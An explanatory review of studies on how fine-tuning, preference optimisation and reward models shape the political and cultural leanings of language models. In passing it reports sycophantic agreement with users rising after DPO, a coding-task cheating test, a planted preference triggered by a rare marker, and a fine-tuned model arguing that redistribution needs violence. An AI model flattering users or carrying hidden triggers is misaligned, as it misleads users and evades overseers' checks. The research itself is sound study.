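Every saved version of a model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the team averaged these probabilities for each topic. In a sample of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time. As a second check, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 25,000 answers and agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time.

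Two measures describe how a training stage changes a model's stances. Drift magnitude is the change in the share of one stance from the start of the stage to its end. If 30% of a model's answers on immigration are neutral before SFT and 68% afterwards, the drift magnitude for neutrality is 0.38. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the share comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.09 means the share reached that range in the first 9% of the stage.

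"Support" here means support for the topic, which is a left-leaning position on some topics and a right-leaning one on others. A model that became more supportive of everything would move left on abortion and right on the death penalty. The results therefore show when models start or stop taking sides, but are only indirect evidence about whether they lean left or right.

### What the models learned from SFT

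The team compared two SFT datasets. WildChat contains conversations between real users and GPT-3.5, and the team used about 256,000 of them for training. Alpaca contains about 47,000 instructions with answers, mostly written by an older OpenAI model. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

Both datasets nevertheless contain stances. Among the examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Training on each dataset shifted the models' answers towards its majority stance. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 0.38, while Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and raised the supportive share by 0.15. The same contrast appeared on other topics and in the other models.

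With WildChat, the drift time for neutrality on immigration was 0.09, which is about 69,000 examples into three passes through the data. The team saved a version of the model only every 64,000 examples, so the change may have been faster.

The researchers looked more closely at 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and classed 62% as refusals and 38% as balanced discussions. A model that imitates these examples learns to decline, and we can't tell from the three shares whether it still has a lean that it no longer expresses.

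*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, a controlled study from 2026, found that post-training amplified imbalances of opinion in the training text. If that holds for politics, SFT could amplify the left-leaning imbalance in a dataset like Olmo 3's SFT data, in which Ceron and colleagues counted more than six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

### Preference optimisation on ordinary data

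Bhatia and colleagues ran three kinds of preference optimisation on their SFT models: PPO (the classic form of RLHF), DPO and SimPO. PPO and DPO compare the model with its starting point, while SimPO skips that comparison and trains the model until the better answer is more probable than the worse one by a set margin, after adjusting for length.

They used two popular datasets with about 61,000 pairs each: UltraFeedback, which rates answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and HH-RLHF, which compares answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. With UltraFeedback, the shares changed as follows:

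| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration during SFT, so Bhatia and colleagues understate the effect when they describe it as minimal or no drift. The neutral share also fell in all nine comparisons, so this preference data made the models somewhat readier to take a side. Still, none of the changes came close to the 0.38 that WildChat produced.

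The researchers attribute this to the two answers in a pair usually taking much the same stance and differing in length, tone or style. For example, a thorough answer in favour of a carbon tax might be preferred to a curt one that is also in favour. Training on such a pair would do little to change the model's stance on the tax.

### Why a lean survives when the raters ignore it

The mathematics of RLHF leads to the same conclusion. Training tries to maximise

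average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, usually the SFT model, and β (beta) sets how much each unit of movement costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the solution. For each possible answer,

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

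where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 80% of a model's answers support a policy, 20% oppose it, and reward depends only on which side an answer takes. If both sides earn the same reward, the exponential multiplies both shares by the same factor, dividing by Z cancels that factor, and the split stays at 80/20 for any β.

If opposing answers receive a reward 1 higher than supporting ones, then at β = 1 their weight rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × e, or 0.54, while the weight of supporting answers stays at 0.8. Opposing answers then make up 0.54/1.34, or about 40%, of the total, so most answers still support the policy even though the raters clearly favoured opposition. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the opposing share rises to 99.98%.

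A lean can therefore survive preference optimisation if the preference data favour neither side, or if they favour one only weakly and the penalty is strong. If the data strongly favour one side and the penalty is weak, training will move the model to that side from almost any starting point.

The formula also implies that two models trained with the same rewards keep the same gap in log-odds, because training adds the reward difference divided by β to each model's original log-odds. Suppose one model starts at 70% support and another at 50%, and supporting answers have a reward advantage of 1. At β = 1 they end at 86% and 73%, a difference that would still show up in a survey. At β = 0.1 both end above 99.99%, so no user would notice the difference, even though the gap in log-odds is unchanged.

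Raters who are more balanced than the model don't necessarily make it more balanced. If they prefer the supporting answer in 60% of comparisons, the standard reward model scores that answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 1, a model that starts out choosing the supporting answer 80% of the time then chooses it 86% of the time, further from the raters' 60%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that such a mismatch between model and raters arises whenever the starting model is not evenly split between the two answers.

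All of this describes the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. It also takes the rewards as given, although a reward model may have its own leanings from pretraining.

### What happens when the two answers disagree?

To test whether the pairs explained the small drifts, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the answers did differ in stance. They took 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets and had a large Qwen model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data the supporting answer was always marked as preferred, and in the other the opposing answer was.

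For Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat, the share of the preferred stance changed by these amounts:

| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
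| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO changed the model's opinions substantially, which is strong evidence that the small drifts on ordinary data were not inherent in preference optimisation. The method can change opinions when the preference pairs favour different ones.

The paper's finer claims about the algorithms are shakier. The team concludes that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already favours and moves it only part of the way towards others. That roughly fits the immigration results, although the text reports the 0.46 as a rise in support when the full results show a rise in opposition. It does not fit the abortion results, where opposition rose by 0.90, so at least 90% of the answers ended up opposed. The team's explanation is that DPO's training signal is strongest when the starting model already gives the better answer a high probability. But in Rafailov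 and colleagues' formula, every pair of answers has the same weight at the start of training, however likely the answers are.

PPO hardly changed this model's opinions, and the researchers attribute this to the KL penalty. But they set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.05, and at that value even a small difference in reward should allow a large shift. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was also twenty times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. Some of DPO's apparent effect in the table may therefore come from its larger steps rather than from the algorithm.

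PPO did change opinions in the model that had trained on Alpaca. When opposing answers were the preferred ones in the data, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54, compared with 0.31 for DPO, and it had the larger effect on eight of the 11 topics. A likely reason is that PPO can reinforce only answers that the model writes. A model that has learned from WildChat to stay neutral rarely writes an opposing answer, so PPO has little to reinforce. The evidence for this exception probably comes from a single model, because the published drift magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B after Alpaca are identical in every cell, presumably through a copying error.

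### Does a smaller β hold a DPO model back?

Anyone who wants to preserve or remove a lean with DPO needs to know whether to raise or lower β, and the published accounts conflict. In the usual account, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, as in the formula above. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on a Mistral 7B model by measuring how often it gave the better answer of a pair the higher probability. It did so for 43.5% of pairs before DPO, 49.5% after DPO with β at 0.1, and 70.4% with β at 0.005. DPO at the common setting of 0.1 thus left most of the model's existing preferences between answers in place.

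Bhatia and colleagues give the usual account for PPO, that larger values of β hold the model closer to its starting point, but write that smaller values do so in DPO. They support the DPO claim with a test of several values on one model. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on setting β separately for each pair, describes β in DPO the same way.

Lowering β can move a model further from its starting point or keep it closer. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also multiplies the size of each training step. If β is tiny, the model barely moves unless the learning rate is raised to compensate. In Kruzhilov's experiments, the distance from the starting model was greatest at a β of about 0.003 and smaller at lower and higher values.

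That may not be enough to support the reversed account, because Bhatia and colleagues normally used 0.1, far above that peak, and common optimisers partly hide the effect. The usual account has better support for values near 0.1.

### Is SFT decisive in other models?

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested for a similar pattern in commercial models. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the finished products on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, opportunities to cheat on a coding task and 50,000 prompts from real users. The SFT-only models behaved much like the finished ones, which surprised the team.

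This supports Bhatia and colleagues at a much larger scale, but none of the tests was about political opinions. The team also limits the claim to Gemini and attributes the result to pretraining and SFT together. A reader of the Google DeepMind post asked how much each contributed, and the discussion left the question open. Another reader suggested that Google's later safety training might be ineffective, in which case other companies' models could look quite different.

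*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the training of two large Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the chat model, the preference stayed flat through SFT and rose sharply at DPO. In the reasoning model, it stayed near the base model's level at every stage, including DPO. The chat model's DPO pairs compare ways of responding to a user, while the reasoning model's compare strong and weak reasoning. The two models differ in other ways too, but the result is consistent with the idea that DPO changes a preference when the pairs are relevant to it.

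However, the effect of training on these pairs is not always obvious from reading them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the smaller Olmo 3 chat model agreed with users to please them more than twice as often after DPO. The increase was larger with pairs in which a big Qwen model had written the better answer and a tiny one the worse answer than with pairs chosen by a GPT judge. If the big model is more agreeable than the tiny one, the Olmo model could learn to be more agreeable from thousands of pairs on unrelated subjects. A model might learn a political leaning in the same way if the two models that wrote the answers differed politically, even if no single pair looked political.

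The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) also found the sharpest rise in agreement with a user's stated view at DPO, from 19 to 42 points in the larger Olmo 3.1. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that in the smaller model, SFT changed five of six measures of siding with the user's opinion more than DPO did. SFT lowered three of the six measures and raised the other three. Which stage appears to matter evidently depends on how researchers test for sycophancy.

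Some leanings hardly change after SFT. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured how often a small Olmo 2 model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one. It did so 59.1% of the time after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% late in the reinforcement learning that followed. Like perplexity, though, this measure may miss changes in the assistant's answers.

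### How much was there before post-training?

Bhatia and colleagues did not isolate the contribution of pretraining and left that to future work. They found that SFT "strongly initializes" values, but this finding concerns changes made after pretraining. It is little evidence of where the base model's opinions came from or whether differences between base models persisted. Their design could help answer the second question, because the Llama and Qwen models went through identical SFT.

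Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, did include the base model, but they studied arbitrary choices instead of political opinions. They gave Olmo 3 7B 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and sampled 30 answers to each. If one answer dominated, they posed the same choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a preference deep if the same answer recurred across these situations and shallow if it did not.

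| Stage | Deep preferences | Shallow preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% of requests | 8.0% |
| After SFT | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| Finished model | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Post-training added many preferences, but nearly all of them depended on the wording. The share of deep preferences was already close to its final level before post-training began, though SFT changed some of the preferences themselves. Among the deepest preferences after SFT, the favourite answer matched the base model's in 62.3% of cases.

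If political opinions behave similarly, surveys with one fixed wording would exaggerate the effect of post-training, because they would count the shallow preferences along with the deep ones. But political opinions may behave differently, because developers have many reasons to train a model on how to handle questions about tax policy and no reason to train it on choosing a butterfly.

### Can a few examples change opinions on everything?

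Deliberately changing a model's politics takes little data. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on right-leaning posts from Truth Social or left-leaning posts from Reddit. For SFT, another model wrote an instruction that each post could answer, producing 9,000 right-leaning examples and 11,000 left-leaning ones. For DPO, the same model wrote pairs of opposing answers, 2,800 to train models to the right and 2,300 to train them to the left.

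Both methods moved the models in the intended direction on the Political Compass and in GPT-4's ratings of their answers to a few prompts. Training on the posts as plain text, without instructions, worked less well. This suggests that partisan text influences an assistant's answers more when it is formatted as answers, which would help explain how a small SFT dataset can rival the influence of a vast pretraining corpus.

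The PoliTune data were openly partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested the effect of data that looked harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that favoured either free markets or a larger role for the state. The answers were factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

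The models' views shifted on subjects that the data never mentioned, including criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift across ten such categories was 0.186 to the right for one model and 0.168 to the left for the other. Data that a company might plausibly use had similar effects:

| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
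| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

A GPT-4.1 judge produced these scores, but judges from other model families and a forced-choice test with no judge gave nearly the same pattern. The size of the effect is less certain. In Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, the economics data moved the average by only 0.04 to the right or 0.09 to the left. On the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues used, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved in the expected directions, but only from 0.05 to either 0.01 or 0.07.

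Some answers were extreme. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the model with left-leaning economics training argued that redistribution typically requires violence or a credible threat of it. The right-leaning economics model became more extreme on prompts designed to draw out hard-left views (from 0.11 to 0.31) as well as hard-right views (from 0.09 to 0.28), so fine-tuning seems to have weakened its general restraint in addition to shifting its politics.

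Graham and colleagues suggest that economics lessons can change a model's view on prisons because the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would. When they put five of the training examples in a prompt to the original GPT-4.1, without any training, its answers on other topics often moved in the same direction, but usually by much less. The model must already have associated free-market economics with conservative views on other subjects, and it most likely learned this in pretraining from text by people who hold those views together. If so, pretraining can shape a finished model's politics even when post-training has replaced its original opinions, because pretraining determines which other opinions change along with the new ones.

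Training a model on one opinion doesn't always shift its other opinions in the expected direction. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained models to favour either coastal or southern American teams, with the expectation that their politics would follow the region. Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways and in no clear partisan direction. The models may simply have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any.

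These experiments also fine-tuned finished models almost entirely on the narrow data. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-leaning economics model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning one kept a significant shift in only two of the ten categories. Fifty slanted answers about workplace policy would probably matter far less among the hundreds of thousands of others in a full SFT dataset.

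A slant that runs through much of the dataset would be harder to dilute, and also hard to remove by deleting the examples that show it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering out examples with an unwanted property often works surprisingly poorly. The properties it examines include expressions of negative emotion and confusion about the date. If political leanings behave the same way, a developer could delete every answer about taxes or abortion from the SFT data and still get a model that takes a side on both issues.

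## Do reward models inherit values from the base model?

Developers who want to remove a leaning with RLHF rely on the reward model to score the more balanced answer higher. But the reward model is itself a modified language model, usually one that has had some post-training. Developers replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, the reward, then train the model on preference pairs.

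The preference pairs used to train a reward model cover only some of the ways answers differ. Many compare a correct solution with a wrong one, but few compare an answer that praises loyalty with one that praises freedom. Where the pairs give no guidance, the model's scores presumably depend on what it learned in pretraining. If so, the scores developers use to correct a leaning from pretraining could reintroduce it.

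### "Love" and "Freedom"

Christian and colleagues tested reward models with one-word answers. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had given reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and computed the reward for every token in the vocabulary, which guarantees finding the highest-scoring one. A reward model based on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one based on Meta's Llama preferred versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

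To test whether the pattern was general, the team took six Llama-based and four Gemma-based reward models from RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often reward models pick the better of two answers. The team wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and used the models to score words from two lists that psychologists use to study values. The first list contains agency words, about individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion words, about relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

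When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed, so the scores depended on the question and not only on the words. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.40 to 0.43, a medium effect.

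The Llama-based models favoured agency only compared with the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

The results for the second list, which covers five moral foundations, were less clear. When the prompt asked for the best thing in the world, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher under both kinds of prompt. A reward model that scores "obedience" highly as both the best and the worst thing probably just gives that word high scores regardless of the prompt,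 so these three differences are weak evidence about values.

The comparison also confounds base model with model size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### What can one-word answers show?

Assistants rarely answer in one word. The earlier work also included searches for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens, which turned up the same broad pattern. That is reassuring, but nine tokens is still much shorter than a typical answer.

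A more serious limitation is that the study compares ranks, while RLHF depends on the size of the reward differences. If "freedom" scores 0.01 higher than "love", it ranks higher, but the difference would have almost no effect on training. The words are also only loosely related to political positions. People on the left and the right both appeal to freedom, and a reward model that scores "family" highly could favour either side on childcare.

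Small changes in the prompt can also change a reward model's apparent values. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested whether reward models give the more pleasant of two situations the higher score. One model with a very high RewardBench score did so for only 42% of pairs, worse than chance. When the prompt explicitly asked for a pleasant situation, the figure rose to 69%. Christian and colleagues partly guard against this problem by using 54 prompts, although all 54 are variations on two questions.

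### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models behind them should show it too. Christian and colleagues gave the same prompts to the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability each model gave them. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. This difference could have come from Google's and Meta's post-training, but the base versions of both models showed the same split. It therefore began in pretraining, though the comparison doesn't show how much post-training added.

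The team also compared the models through an implicit reward. The formula that gives RLHF's ideal new model also works backwards: given any two models, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second. For each answer to a prompt,

implicit reward = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + c

where β is the weight of the KL penalty and c is the same for every answer. Here is an example with invented probabilities, with β = 1 and c = 0:

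| Answer | Gemma (old) | Llama (new) | Implicit reward | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 2% | 40% | 3.00 | 0.63 |
| Love | 50% | 10% | −1.61 | −0.48 |
| A meaningless token | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

A reward model would have to score "Freedom" 4.61 points above "Love" to turn this Gemma into this Llama. But the meaningless token gets the highest reward, even though neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities to get the weighted score in the last column. They checked this measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience". Those ten words then had the ten highest weighted scores.

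For the real models, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three tuned Gemma 2 models with seven tuned Llama 3 models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size. Part of that growth may come from larger models being more certain of their answers, since the weighted score rises when a model concentrates its probability on one word.

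### How much preference data does it take to close the gap?

The ten reward models differed in size, and many differed in training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same settings and data for both. The data came from Skywork, which has about 77,000 preference pairs, and from Unified Feedback, from which they drew sets of between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs.

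With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first measurement and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families". The ranks stabilised about a third of the way through training, before the models, at 16 pairs per step, had been trained on every pair once. The rest of the training, including a full second pass through the data, did not close the gap.

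More data narrowed the difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models, and with roughly 100,000 pairs or more it largely disappeared. However, a Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the others at the largest amount of data.

Two reward models from other developers also kept a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

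The figure of 100,000 is not a general threshold, because it comes from two small models and one pair of values, and because the team trained with LoRA, which may leave more of the original model in place than full training would. Still, the two popular preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used are smaller than that, so a reward model trained on either one might well keep some of its base model's values.

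Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested a more practical trait, deference to a user's wrong answer, in three reward models that Skywork had trained in the same way from different base models. They took questions that each reward model could judge correctly without any suggestion from the user, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The Qwen-based model with 8 billion weights favoured the wrong answer 24% of the time, and the Llama-based model of the same size 31%. But a Qwen-based model with only 0.6 billion weights favoured it 43% of the time, so size mattered more than family for this trait.

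### The same pattern in assistants

Differences between base models can also persist in the assistants themselves. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied how models choose between honesty and kindness. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted. The model picks a reply from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". From many of these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight a model puts on being informative, making the listener feel good and how the speaker comes across.

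Researchers post-trained a Qwen and a Llama model on each of two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using both DPO and PPO, producing eight versions. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback made both models more informative than HH-RLHF did, but Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout, and neither dataset made the two models' overall profiles converge.

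For PPO, Murthy and colleagues used the same Llama-based reward model for both assistants, so the lasting difference cannot have come from different reward models. One difference did vanish under PPO, where all four versions ended up at about the same value for how much the speaker wants to appear informative rather than kind. The researchers attribute the lasting differences to the base models and their pretraining data, but they started from versions that Alibaba and Meta had already tuned, so some of the differences could come from that earlier tuning.

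### Do reward models lean left?

The findings on agency and communion show that reward models can inherit values from the base model, but not that inheritance explains the political lean of assistants. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on politics directly. GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The larger models leaned further left, but they also differed in data and training methods.

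The team then tried to remove subjective preferences from the training. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of facts about science, well-known people and places, and everyday life, with the few political examples removed. Eleven of the 12 resulting reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher. To check whether the wording of the facts was responsible, the team trained a simple model that uses only three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean on just one of the four datasets.

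Fulay and colleagues leave open why their fact-trained reward models lean left. The models may have inherited the lean from Pythia, the model family they were all built on, whose training corpus leans left by Ceron and colleagues' count. But Fulay and colleagues did not measure the base models' leanings or repeat the test with another model family. Training on facts could also have created the lean, for instance if the models learned to reward statements that sound like mainstream science.

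*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the goals of alignment themselves overlap with left-leaning principles. The paper does not measure this overlap, but it could also explain why ordinary preference data produce a lean. This explanation fits less well with the results on taxes, where both groups of reward models scored the right-leaning statements higher, and on the death penalty, where the fact-trained models did so too.

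A newer study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), seems to contradict the finding of a left lean. It compared seven reward models with 60 groups of Americans, using Pew survey questions and the same similarity measure as Santurkar and colleagues. The models were most similar to people from the South and people with less formal education. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group barely changed the result. Two of the seven models had leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' study.

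The similarity measure may explain the conflict. Elle converted each model's rewards into probabilities, which are nearly even when the rewards for different answers are close. As with Santurkar and colleagues' base models, a close match may then depend more on how evenly a group's answers are spread than on its politics. This would also explain why the seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. If the shared order does reflect values, it points to something the models share, such as similar preference data, since their base models differ.

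### A biased reward model with an unaffected assistant

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found a strong bias in a reward model that did not seem to reach the assistant. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and had the Starling 7B reward model score each of 181 countries as an answer. For questions about something bad, they reversed the ranking.

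On average, the reward model ranked the United States above 99.4% of other countries, with only Morocco higher. For countries that also appear in Gallup polls, its ranking was close to the American public's, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023.

Starling's developers had used this reward model to tune an assistant based on Mistral 7B. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries by how well the assistant predicted the same answers. This ranking resembled those of other Mistral-based models and had little in common with the reward model's. They conclude that questions like these probably did not come up in preference training, so the rewards never changed the assistant's answers to them from those of its base model.

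That explanation is sensible, but the test may have missed a change. Perplexity can stay almost the same when a model's answers to users change, and Ryan and colleagues did not report how the assistant answered questions about countries. The reward model's ranking also correlated poorly with every language model in the study, from both the Llama and Mistral families. Either the reward model did not inherit its ranking from a model like these, or perplexity and reward measure such different things that comparing them cannot show whether the bias carried over.

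### When does a reward bias reach the assistant?

In RLHF, the reward model scores only the assistant's answers to the training prompts. If no prompt leads to answers that favour one country over another, a reward model's bias about countries has no direct effect.

When the prompts do cover the subject, even a small bias can matter if the KL penalty is weak. The risk is greater when the assistant and the reward model come from the same base model, because they may share a leaning. Fein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that RLHF works better when the two match, which gives developers a reason to pair them this way.

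Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, showed that a reward favouring a political leaning does shift the assistant's politics when the training prompts are political. They built a reward from separate scores for many kinds of behaviour, including liberal and conservative argument, and varied the weights on those two scores. For each prompt, they picked the candidate answer with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. All three models they tested moved in the intended direction, including on political topics left out of the training.

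They also altered preference data about job recommendations so that the preferred answer more often matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned this bias and passed it on to the tuned models, which then gave more stereotyped recommendations for films as well as jobs. The bias came from the preference data, but tuning would pass on a bias that the reward model inherited from its base model in the same way.

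Reinforcement learning may pass on less of a reward model's values. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a preference for an odd stylistic habit, such as a short row of emojis, that applied only when a document contained a rare marker. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data, and the habit appeared only faintly in the tuned models. A test with a 10% false-positive rate detected 67% of the affected models on one dataset and 60% on another. A general leaning in a reward model could have more influence, because it would affect every prompt on which answers differ in that respect.

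*BiasReducer* (2026) edited a reward model to reduce its preference for long and flattering answers. Assistants trained with the edited model by reinforcement learning were less wordy and less sycophantic than those trained with the original.

These experiments show that reward biases can reach an assistant, but they all used biases that were planted or already well known. Christian and colleagues infer from the highest-scoring words that the inherited difference will affect assistants too, but they did not tune an assistant to test this. They published the reward models from their controlled runs, so another team could tune two copies of the same assistant, one with the Gemma-based reward model and one with the Llama-based one, and compare their answers.

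## What happens to cultural values and to the range of views?

A survey score shows the average of a model's answers. But people in every country disagree with one another, and a tuned model could keep its base model's average while losing most of the variation in its answers. Studying cultural leanings therefore means asking both whose values a model expresses by default and how many different views it can still express.

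### A shift towards American opinion

Ryan and colleagues, who found that a reward model ranked countries much as Americans do, also ran an early test of models' opinions before and after alignment. They asked nine models 245 survey questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. The models were the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, four chat models built on them, and the SFT versions of three of those chat models.

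For each question, the team compared the model's probabilities for the answers with the shares of people who chose them. The similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This is how much more closely Llama 2 matched Americans than it matched people elsewhere:

| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
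| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The other models showed similar trends. All the base models matched Nigerians better than Americans, but after tuning they matched Americans better. The comparisons with Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

These figures are differences, so they don't show that the chat models moved closer to Americans in absolute terms. The base models' resemblance to Nigerians may also just reflect evenly spread probabilities, as with Santurkar and colleagues' base models.

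The nationality of human raters cannot fully explain the shift. Meta used human ratings for Llama 2 Chat, while the developers of the other three chat models used ratings from GPT-4, and all four models shifted the same way. However, GPT-4 may have acquired similar preferences in its own training.

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) extended the comparison to 66 countries. They asked eight tuned models to give a percentage for each possible answer to 144 questions from the World Values Survey. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 with the United States and Chile and 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar. Although a Chinese company built the model, it did not match China especially well.

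A country whose opinions are near the average will match almost any model fairly well, so Liu and colleagues also compared each country with the average of human opinion. Chile was closer to that average than to DeepSeek-R1. The United States was about equally close to both, and some other rich countries were closer to the model. This tilt is milder than the raw ranking suggests.

It's also debatable whether these percentages are opinions. A model that writes "31%" next to "strongly agree" is describing some population, and a question in English may lead it to describe English speakers.

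### Pretraining text or post-training choices?

Western-leaning answers have two main explanations. The first is that pretraining text is mostly English and carries its writers' values. The second is that developers choose examples and ratings that favour Western answers. Ryan and colleagues found that English made up 87% of the SFT data for one of their chat models and 99.9% for another.

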